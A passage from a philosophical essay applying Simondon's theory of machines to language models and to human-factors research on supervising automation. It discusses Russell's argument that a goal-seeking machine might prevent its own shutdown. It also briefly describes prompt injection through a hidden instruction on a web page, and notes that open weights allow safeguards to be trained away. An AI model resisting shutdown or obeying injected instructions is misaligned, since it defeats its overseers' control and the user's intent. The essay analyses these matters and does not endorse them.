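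The computer scientist Stuart Russell extends the argument to systems that can plan. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off first. If it can predict this and chooses whatever action makes success most likely, it may act to prevent anyone from switching it off. Simondon recognised only two ways for a machine to turn against people, malfunction and revolt. Russell's machine has not malfunctioned, and it has not revolted in Simondon's sense because its ends have not changed, so Simondon's dismissal of the robot does not answer Russell's argument.

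A fear of machines can be tested by restating it without psychological words. "The machine wants to survive" can become "the program selects actions that keep it running, because these raise its chance of reaching its goal". This keeps the argument, and one can then ask whether actual systems plan this well and pursue goals this persistently. "The machine will hate us for enslaving it" cannot be restated this way unless one first shows that the machine can hate. Simondon's criticism applies to fears of this second kind.

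The argument about badly specified goals partly supports Simondon's distrust of slavery as a safeguard. He thought it contradictory to regard machines as potential rebels and then rely on their servitude. Wiener's broom is dangerous because it obeys so well. Making a machine more obedient to a badly chosen instruction would increase the danger, so safety depends on whether people can notice the mistake and correct it.

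Ignorance does not explain the fears of experts either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, while LeCun considers such warnings greatly exaggerated. Technical culture could rule out some bad reasons for fear, but since all three know how the machines work and still disagree, it would not settle how afraid to be.

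### Whether knowledge changes attitudes

If Simondon's diagnosis is right, members of the public who know less about machines should be more inclined both to fear them and to worship them. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) provide some evidence in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They found that people who knew less about AI, as measured by objective tests in most of their seven studies, tended to be more willing to use it. In four opinion polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

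The studies mostly found the opposite. In one, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments. Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. In another, 401 people recruited online reported how often they had used AI tools in the previous six months, and those who knew less had used them more. The result held after the researchers controlled for general knowledge and readiness to adopt new technology.

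Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People who know little about AI are more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. People who know more can see how a program might do this without a sense of humour. In the last study, with 1,006 participants, less knowledgeable people were more willing to rely on AI for tasks that seemed to require distinctly human qualities, while more knowledgeable people were more willing to rely on it for other tasks. Simondon made a very similar point about the washing machine, whose owner values it for its magic.

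The fifth study, of 1,000 people, is the most relevant to his prediction. People who scored lower on AI literacy felt more awe at AI and more fear of its effect on humanity. They also thought it was less capable, so their awe did not come from a higher estimate of its abilities. Fear and something like worship both went with ignorance, as Simondon would expect.

But the relationships are weak. The reported statistics imply that literacy accounted for about 4% of the variation in awe, a little over 1% of the variation in fear and about half a percent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. The study did not distinguish fear of a machine with hostile intentions from fear of losing a job, so it cannot show that the fearful participants believed in Simondon's robot.

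A comparison of 27 countries in the same article is less informative. Each doubling of a country's AI literacy score went with a fall of about six percentage points in the share of people who agreed with favourable statements about AI, or under four points after adjustment for life expectancy, education and income. The score was based on things like job titles, programming activity and online courses, so it measures a country's supply of specialists better than what an ordinary survey respondent knows.

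The researchers measured what people already knew and didn't teach them anything, so a sceptical temperament might lead some people both to read about AI and to avoid using it. The tests also covered topics like where companies use algorithms and what regulations require, whereas Simondon wanted people to understand how a machine operates. A closer test of his remedy would teach a randomly chosen group how a model turns text into predictions, perhaps by having them build a small one, and compare their fear and awe with those of a group that learned something else.

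If such teaching did make people use AI less, Simondon would have no reason to consider it a failure, since he wanted people to understand machines, not buy more of them. Companies might disagree. Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal, and suggest that firms market to people who know less about AI. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) asks marketers where to draw the line between creating excitement and misleading consumers. Simondon had complained that carmakers profited from their customers' ignorance, and sellers of AI may have the same incentive to leave the teaching of technical culture to others.

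## Whether machine learning systems are open machines

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Its instructions are fixed, like those of the calculating machines Simondon knew, yet the same model can translate a letter or find an error in a program, depending on what someone types. It is therefore a good test of his view that automatism and openness are opposites.

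### Training and using a language model

The program first divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose that the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and that only three tokens could follow: "sofa", "roof" and "piano". The model gives each a score, say 2, 1 and 0. It calculates the scores by combining numbers that represent the text with other numbers called weights, of which a large model has many billions. A standard formula then turns each score *z* into a probability:

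*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z* / *T*).

*T* is a setting called the temperature. When *T* is 1, the three tokens have probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%.

During training, the text already contains the correct next word. If that word is "roof", to which the model gave a probability of 0.245, the error is −log₂ 0.245, or about 2 bits. A probability of 1 would have made the error zero. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Here, this raises the score for "roof" and lowers the other two scores. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or code that passes tests.

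After training, developers normally leave the weights fixed. To produce an answer, the software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. In the earlier formula *y* = *f*(*c*, *s*), the weights are part of the construction *c*, and the text is the signal *s*.

### What a prompt can change

The prompt, the text a user supplies, gives the model a margin of indeterminacy. With the same weights, one prompt leads to a recipe and another to a tax calculation. The prompt enters at a place the builders provided for it and directs energy from a separate source, the electricity that powers the chips.

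Many models also receive information while they work. Developers connect them to search engines, calculators and programs that run code, and the results come back as more text. If code the model wrote fails, the error message becomes part of the prompt and affects the next attempt. The model's rules stay fixed during a run, like those of Simondon's calculating machine, but what it does can change at every step.

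As Simondon would expect, a language model's structure limits what it can take in. A text-only model cannot respond to tone of voice, and it receives written words as tokens rather than letters. "Strawberry" may be split into two or three tokens, so the model can count the r's only if training has connected those tokens with their spelling. Early chatbots often miscounted them.

The model does less well by another of Simondon's standards. He wanted a machine's indeterminacy to be concentrated at certain critical points, but any token in a prompt can affect the output, and the model receives instructions in the same input as the material it works on. If a user asks for a summary of a web page where someone has hidden the sentence "recommend this product", the model may recommend the product. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers try to prevent it by training models to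 ignore instructions in retrieved text, which amounts to localising the indeterminacy after the fact.

### Temperature and randomness

The margin of indeterminacy is different from the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, though people may confuse the two. The temperature setting shows the difference. Lowering *T* from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The probabilities become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the entropy of the output falls from about 1.20 to 0.64 bits. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, and the entropy is zero. None of this changes what the model responds to, because the model still computes the same scores and a different prompt would still change them.

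Lowering the temperature can even make the output depend more on the prompt. Suppose a second prompt, just as likely as the first, reverses the scores to 0, 1 and 2. The mutual information between prompt and token is then 0.36 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.77 bits at 0.5. At 0 it is 1 bit, because the prompt can be identified from the token. Randomness in a language model therefore obscures the prompt's effect on the output, much as hiss in an amplifier obscures the signal.

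Longo, in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, accuses developers of adding randomness to make their machines look creative. He mentions two common methods: top-k sampling, in which the software chooses among the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, in which it chooses among the most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a set value. Longo is right that chance alone creates nothing of interest, but randomness has practical uses. Without it, at a temperature of 0, some models get stuck repeating a phrase. Randomness also lets a programmer generate twenty different versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests, though the information then comes from the tests.

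### Variation that nobody chose

*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, 2025) makes a bolder claim for randomness. Models often give varying answers even at a temperature of 0. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Karelin and colleagues argue that chips working in parallel add numbers in an unpredictable order, and that the network amplifies the tiny differences until the answers diverge. No run can then be repeated exactly, which they think gives these systems a "mortal" quality, like that of living things, and may even help to explain their abilities.

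They also propose a test. If engineers can remove the randomness without affecting what the system does, it has no constructive role.

By October 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines had removed a source of variation in language models' answers. According to its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the operations that produce an answer give the same result every time for the same set of requests. But a server handles many users' requests together, and the number in each batch affects how the chips group their additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the engineers ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the grouping, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards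 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second team adopted the method.

This variation has no constructive role by the test that Karelin and colleagues propose, since the repaired system answers as well as before, though somewhat more slowly. Their more modest point, that noise during training can make a network more robust, may well be right. But a pseudo-random number generator, which is deterministic, can supply that noise, so this point does not support the idea of mortality.

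The effect of batch size is not a margin of indeterminacy in Simondon's sense either. Batch size is external to the model and influences its output, but the builders did not design the model to respond to it, just as nobody designs the looseness in a worn lathe.

### Training and learning

In the note on individuation that Alombert reprints, Simondon says that a machine adapts by reducing the difference between its goal and its actual result. Developers train a language model in much this way, by reducing its prediction error. Simondon would therefore classify this training as *dressage*, which makes behaviour more stereotyped and ties it to one environment, rather than as learning, which adds to a being's stock of schemes.

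The method of training a language model fits *dressage*, but the result looks more like learning. The model's prediction error falls only if it can continue a physics textbook, a Portuguese novel and a computer program, each with its own regularities. Training toward a single fixed goal can therefore produce a large stock of schemes when the material is varied enough. Simondon did not consider this possibility, probably because the self-adjusting machines of his time each dealt with one narrow environment.

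The two marks of *dressage*, stereotyped behaviour and dependence on one environment, can also occur separately. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues compared models trained only to imitate sample answers with models also trained on human preferences. The further training made the models' answers less varied, but it also helped them deal with requests unlike those in their training.

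Simondon also held that an automaton never incorporates what it acquires into its structure, and never changes by the sudden jumps that mark a living individual's crises. Training contradicts the first claim, because everything the model acquires goes into its weights. Power and colleagues found something like the jumps in 2022, when they trained a small network on division in a number system that starts again after 96, as a clock does after 12. The network learned the examples it was shown within about a thousand steps. It took close to a million to do as well on the others, and most of that improvement came late and quickly. Nanda and colleagues examined a similar network in 2023 and found that it had begun building a general method, based on sines and cosines, well before its accuracy jumped.

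This reorganisation gave the network a new way to reduce its error, but it is not a conversion in Simondon's sense because what counted as an error did not change.

### Learning after training

A model can also learn from its prompt. If a user gives it three English sentences with their translations into an invented language, it can often translate a fourth, although its weights have not changed. It loses this ability in a new conversation that does not include the examples.

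Simondon said that an automaton merely puts information in reserve. This is true of the weights, which do not change, but it describes the conversation poorly. In the 1958 book, he distinguished living memory from a recording because in living memory past experience shapes how new experience is received. The three examples in the prompt shape how the model processes the fourth sentence, so learning within a prompt meets this condition for as long as the conversation lasts.

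Continual learning, in which the weights keep changing while people use the model, would make the effect permanent. Karelin and colleagues note that current models usually cannot modify themselves. One obstacle is that new training can erase what a model learned earlier. McCloskey and Cohen showed this in 1989 with a network they had taught to add 1 to other digits. When they then taught it to add 2, it quickly lost the ability to do the earlier sums. Engineers can reduce such losses by mixing old examples with the new ones.

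A model that kept its old abilities while acquiring new ones would fit most of Simondon's description of learning. It still could not change its ends unless its learning could alter the standard used to evaluate it in training. Some developers already use models to grade answers during training, but the developers write the principles for grading.

### One model for many tasks

Simondon's first premise was that making a machine automatic sacrifices many of its possible uses. Language models are a stronger counterexample than the programmable computer. A computer needs a separate program for each task, so Simondon could reply that its versatility comes from the programmer. A language model can translate, summarise or write code even though nobody wrote a program for any of these tasks. The user only describes the task, and can change the description halfway through.

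De Freitas, in *Technics and Text*, uses Simondon's ideas to argue that ever larger networks, which need more computing power, text and lithium, will end in what she calls maladaptation. She believes an open machine is buried in this bloated technology. The largest models do depend on very special conditions, including data centres with steady power and cooling, like the greenhouse plant in Simondon's account of over-adaptation. But smaller models run on an ordinary laptop, so the dependence comes from size. Since larger models have generally had a wider range of uses, over-adaptation here does not come with the loss of uses that Simondon expected.

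### A counterexample in algebra

De Freitas also quotes Simondon's statement that a living being can change the form of a problem, while for the machine "there are no problems, only data". A mathematical result from 2026 makes it possible to test this claim.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the rule that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a polynomial inverse, which turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* − *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches areas or volumes near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that a rule has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample, which showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.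 The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), observed that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

In one respect this was a question in Simondon's sense. The conjecture fixed in advance what would count as a counterexample, and a computer can check one by algebra. But Tao's observation rules out finding one by the kind of trial and error that Ashby's homeostat carried out. Finding the counterexample required a way to narrow down the possibilities, which the conjecture did not provide.

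Longo denies that language models can do this sort of mathematics. He argues that every new proof requires new concepts, and that models cannot produce proofs by contradiction because these need longer chains of connections than the models can form. Current models routinely write proofs by contradiction, so that claim is false. His claim about new concepts is harder to judge because it depends on how new a concept has to be.

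Simondon had two marks of a problem, and they give different results here. If solving a problem means recasting its terms, a machine can probably do it, and his statement about data is out of date. If one of the terms must be the solver, Fable did not face a problem, because nothing about its own existence or aims depended on the answer. But by that standard, a mathematician who finds a counterexample in an afternoon and goes home unchanged has also only answered a question, while someone who has spent twenty years trying to prove the conjecture and must now decide what to work on does face a problem. The stricter standard therefore marks a real difference between people and machines in what is at stake for them, not in what they can discover. One can accept this without believing that the model works like a human mind, a myth that *Technical imagining* (Kerruish, 2025) uses Simondon to oppose.

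### Explaining a credit decision

The tests so far have concerned signals. A separate question is whether people can alter a machine learning system, and most users cannot. Explainable AI, a group of methods that show why a system produced a particular output, may be a first step toward changing this. Some methods show how much each factor affected the output, while others present similar cases or replace the system with a few simple rules that give nearly the same results.

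In *Openness and closure*, Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025) ask whether such methods could make an AI system an open machine. They apply Simondon's concept of information to the person who receives the explanation. An explanation informs people only if it changes how they understand the system and what they can do with it, so no single explanation could suit everyone.

Their main example is a system that decides whether a bank should give someone credit. It would first tell the applicant which factors affected the score, such as income and credit history. It would then show where the data came from and how the bank chose and weighed them. The applicant could try out scenarios, such as having a higher income. Someone who understood all this could negotiate different terms or join a campaign or lawsuit to change the rules. The applicant and the bank's developers might even come to doubt that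 anyone should automate such decisions.

The example shows the limits of explanation. Trying out a higher income changes the signal *s* and reveals how the system responds, but the weighting of income is part of the construction *c*, which only the bank can change. Morato and colleagues accept this and say that most methods of explanation do not let users modify the system, and that many companies actively discourage people from "gaming" it. The companies have a reason to do so, because applicants who knew that the number of open accounts affected their score might close a few without becoming any more likely to repay. Keeping the scoring rules secret makes this harder, but it also protects bad rules from criticism.

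In the example, then, an applicant who understands the formula would have to change it through politics and law. American lenders must already give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but this does not oblige them to change the formula. Morato and his co-authors also see a circularity, because people need some technical culture to use the explanations that are supposed to help create it.

An explanation can also be wrong. The three authors show ChatGPT explaining how it counted the days between two dates by displaying a short program. If the system ran that program, the explanation is a good one, though it leaves out how the model came to write the program. When no program runs, the model's account is less reliable. Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the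 sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

There may be a simpler solution for credit scoring. Morato and colleagues cite work by Rudin and Radin showing that, in many important decisions, opaque models perform no better than models simple enough for people to read. A bank that used such a simple model would not need a second program to explain it. Nobody has yet built a language model this easy to read.

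### Open weights and the inside of the network

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the model and change it. This makes the model much more like Simondon's open object. Owners can train it further on their own material without adjusting every weight. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the original weights stay fixed and the owner trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition can consist of two tables of 4,096 by 8, which together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. The owner can remove or replace the addition and keep the original weights, which are expensive to train. Simondon recommended this combination of durable and replaceable parts.

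Many developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data, so an owner can extend the model but cannot rebuild it or trace the source of a fault. Open weights also make it easy to train away a model's safeguards. Simondon did not have to consider this with his woodworking machines, since a badly altered planer mainly endangers the person using it.

Someone who trains a model further sees only whether its answers improve, not how it works, whereas a mechanic who replaces a piston knows what the piston does. Interpretability researchers try to learn how models work by studying what happens inside networks. In 2022 Meng and colleagues located weights that a model's answers about a particular fact depended on, and edited them to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This kind of repair is still far from reliable. Cohen and colleagues found the following year that such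 edits often failed to carry over to other facts that should have changed as well.

How well it can work depends partly on whether a network has separable parts. Many researchers have thought that a typical neuron, one of the network's small calculating units, responds to several unrelated concepts. In Simondon's terms, a part of a concrete machine does several jobs that help one another, as the fins on his engine both cool and stiffen the cylinder head. A neuron that responds to both legal language and pictures of dogs also does several jobs, but neither would help the other, and anyone who altered the neuron for one purpose might spoil it for the other.

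In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the usual view. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have a single main job, if one counts their positive and negative responses separately. If that holds for other models, networks will be easier to repair than most researchers expected.

### Automaton, open machine or neither

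On one view, machine learning is automatism brought to perfection. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Machine, organism and language*, traces neural networks back to the cyberneticians' interest in self-organisation, and argues that in AI self-organisation is a principle of automation and control rather than of autonomy. On his account, a model adjusts its own weights to reproduce relations that people have already established through work and language. He does not base this argument on Simondon, but the note on individuation supports a similar conclusion, since a model in training serves an end that its developers chose.

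Anyone who classes language models as automata has to give up Simondon's main reasons for ranking automatism low, because these models have a very wide range of uses and produce results that are far from rudimentary. One can still object to the purposes they serve and to the power of their owners, but those objections do not concern their technical quality.

Reigeluth took nearly the opposite position in 2017, when he proposed considering machine learning as far from automatism as possible. He argued that people value learning algorithms for outputs that nobody expected. Unexpected outputs are not enough to make a machine open, since a faulty amplifier also produces them. A better argument for openness is that prompts, documents and tool results determine what a language model does and can redirect it while it works.

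Those who call a machine learning system an open machine must admit that it is usually a closed object for the people who use it. They also face a difficulty with Simondon's larger argument. He thought that open machines need a human being to interpret between them, but a language model can read one program's output and write the code that passes it to another. The better it does this, the less its openness is evidence that a person is needed. Reigeluth suggests a partial answer in a more recent abstract for a 2025 conference panel (in Iapaolo, Aires and Rella, *Simondon and AI*, 2025). He insists that AI systems do not work by themselves and depend on social interactions. That is true, but a system can depend on people for maintenance and data without needing them as interpreters.

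Others doubt that Simondon's vocabulary fits machine learning at all. Raffaele Buono, who spent 18 months observing a robotics laboratory, presented a case from it to the same panel. The laboratory used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. One network had arranged red and blue pixels neatly in the space these numbers define, and Buono asked what would happen to a purple pixel. He argues that such a misfit can lead people to reorganise what they perceive, as in Simondon's account of how two flat images give depth, whereas the network absorbs the difference into its existing arrangement. In *AI after Simondon* (2026), the panel's organisers say the case raises the question of whether Simondon's concepts really apply to such operations.

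The purple pixel is weak evidence about machine learning in general, because purple does lie between red and blue, so a network that puts it there is correct. Depth is a harder test. In 2017 Godard and colleagues trained a network to estimate depth from a single photograph, using pairs of photographs from two cameras side by side and no measured distances. But they had designed the network to estimate the sideways shift between the two views, so they had supplied the new dimension themselves. Buono's doubt is therefore reasonable for that network, but this example does not rule out a network that could find a dimension its designers had not provided.

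Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the machine. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) points out that a response never comes from the model alone, because the interface, the instructions and the training texts all contribute to it. The same paper warns against treating every exchange with a model as individuation in Simondon's strict sense. The machine could be the file of weights, which is fixed and does nothing until someone runs it, or the whole service, which changes constantly and includes the human engineers who update it.

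This is a reason to specify the machine and the period, as Simondon's margin of indeterminacy already required for the player piano, rather than to abandon his concepts. Those who reject his vocabulary have to concede that it gives clear answers about temperature, prompts and published weights. His habit of treating automatism and openness as a trade-off fits machine learning systems badly, because a language model can work for hours without intervention and still respond to every new piece of text it receives.

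## What research on supervising automation shows

When a machine can run for hours by itself, its owners often ask someone to watch it. Simondon had a low opinion of this arrangement and contrasted the overseer, who only checks whether machines obey, with a coordinator who works among machines and decides how they act on one another. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have measured how well overseers do. Simondon admired Faverge's work on fitting machines to their operators, but the researchers discussed below do not appear to have drawn on Simondon, so where they agree with him, they do so on their own evidence.

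### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate whatever they know how to, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks. Usually the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

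Operators need both practice and a current picture of the process to take over from automation. When experienced operators move a process to a new temperature, they make a few well-timed adjustments and the temperature soon settles. Beginners correct too much or too late, so the temperature swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for a year may control the process like a beginner. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and the task is harder than usual because something has probably gone wrong.

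Watching is no easier. Bainbridge concludes from laboratory studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do this instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. When engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. People can only check whether the results look acceptable. If Bainbridge is right, an overseer often can't know whether the machine obeys, which is all Simondon's overseer needs to know.

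She also points out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, which counts against Simondon. Suppose a factory draws 40 litres of water a minute from a tank, and a controller keeps the level constant by adjusting an inlet valve that can supply up to 60. The tank then cracks, and the leak grows by one litre a minute every hour. The level stays constant for twenty hours, until the valve is fully open, and then begins to fall. Someone filling the tank by hand would probably have noticed much earlier that they had to keep opening the valve further.

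The controller is an open machine in Simondon's sense because it responds to the water level, but this sensitivity also hides the leak. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor unusual movements, in this case the valve's. So a machine that takes in information about its surroundings can still leave people uninformed unless its designers make it show what it is doing.

Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thinks training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, not fixed responses. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. She adds that if an operator merely carries out a computer's instructions, the computer could activate a more reliable device instead. Simondon would have agreed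 with both remarks, since he wanted people to learn general patterns of regulation and to stop doing what a technical object can do for them.

### Levels of automation

How much an operator loses may depend on what the machine takes over. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the fifth, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. At the tenth, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

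Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A car's navigation system, for example, gathers traffic reports and chooses a route, but a person still drives. Parasuraman and his co-authors observe that automation changes what people do and can create "new coordination demands on the human operator". They mean the work of dealing with the automation itself, whereas Simondon's coordinator relates several machines to one another.

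These levels describe how a person and a machine divide a decision, while Simondon's margin of indeterminacy concerns the signals to which the machine responds. A pacemaker that senses the heart's own beats is at the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the patient has no say in when it sends a pulse, but it is also open to information. Research on levels of automation therefore tests Simondon's claims about people, but mostly not his ranking of machines.

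### Losing track of an automated task

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested Bainbridge's concern in 1995, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They studied situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car trip with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. The five conditions ranged from no help to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

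Those who had lost situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. They still knew the basic facts about the trip but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working with the information to passively receiving it. This supports Simondon's view that someone who stands outside an operation does not grasp it, even when all the facts are on display. However, the people who did better were performing the task themselves, not coordinating machines.

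Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with Simondon's view. Thirty people performed a computer task at various levels of automation, which occasionally failed. In normal operation, their performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but this arrangement made them worse at recovering from a failure. The experiment suggests that handling tools may help keep people ready to step in, whereas Simondon thought that people lose nothing essential when a machine takes over that work.

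Some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on did worse at these mental tasks. Bainbridge had worried about both kinds of skill, but Simondon cared about understanding, which the pilots had kept less well than manual control.

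People also follow automatic advice even when they can see better evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simple simulated flying task. All had reliable gauges, and half also had a computer aid that announced events requiring a response. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

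Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. They knew their field well and could examine the mammograms themselves, so technical knowledge alone does not make someone a reliable overseer.

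### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Some researchers think that the more a system does for people, the worse they cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They cite a 2014 meta-analysis, co-written by three of them, that covered 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as a computer that only diagnoses a fault and one that also chooses the repair.

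The meta-analysis uses Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Tau is 1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it declines with every step. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation had failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness.

The harm was greatest when automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. This fits Simondon's objection to leaving people outside the operation, but the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, both from the same Berlin laboratory. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and rankings do not measure how large the losses were.

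Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the effect on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator worked with a computer system that helped them run test procedures. Higher degrees of automation did not make the operators worse at dealing with failures, and their awareness improved on the measure used. Wickens and colleagues reply that the lack of harm is unsurprising, because the operators still had the computer system's help when a valve in the plant failed. They also point out that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

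The reply is right about the valve, but the experiment still matters because plants break down too, not just the computers that control them. Automation may help operators deal with plant failures but make it harder for them to deal with failures of the automation itself. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to Kaber, argue that the field should spend less time on artificial tasks and more on the problems that designers of real systems face.

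Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it does not follow that less automation is better. Suppose that a higher degree of automation brings a gain *G* each time it works and an extra loss *L* each time it fails, and that it fails with probability *p*. It is worth having, on average, if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

If the loss is 99 times the gain, more automation is worthwhile when it fails less than once in a hundred times, so designers can justify automation that leaves people helpless if it rarely fails. But Endsley, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), describes a conundrum in which greater reliability lowers people's awareness and makes them less likely to take over successfully. So the loss *L* may rise as the failure probability *p* falls, and an engineer who assumes that *L* is constant will overestimate the benefit.

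### People working with AI

Experiments with AI have had similar results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the person made the result worse when the AI was better, but the combination usually improved on both when the person was better. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, such as whether an image is fake. On tasks that involved creating something, they showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance.

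These results are stronger evidence against the overseer than against the coordinator. In most of the experiments, the AI gave an answer and a person decided whether to accept it. Only three divided the task between the person and the AI beforehand, which is closer to what a coordinator would do. Researchers have therefore shown fairly well that a person who approves or rejects answers often adds little, but they have hardly tested Simondon's alternative.

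In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with working without the chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants oversaw the chatbot poorly, but they had a good reason to use it, since by the calculation above it helped on average unless it was wrong more than 62.5% of the time.

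Some of the best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had begun to use an AI system that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń's team looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

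A fall of six percentage points is large, and it happened quickly. But the researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random, and the number of examinations also rose sharply in the second period, so haste or tiredness may explain part of the fall. A randomised trial in which some doctors use the system and others don't would give better evidence.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that overseeing them degrades the overseer. Some of its evidence is indirect, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The Polish study is more relevant because its doctors had to do the same task without the system that had been helping them.

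### Air France 447

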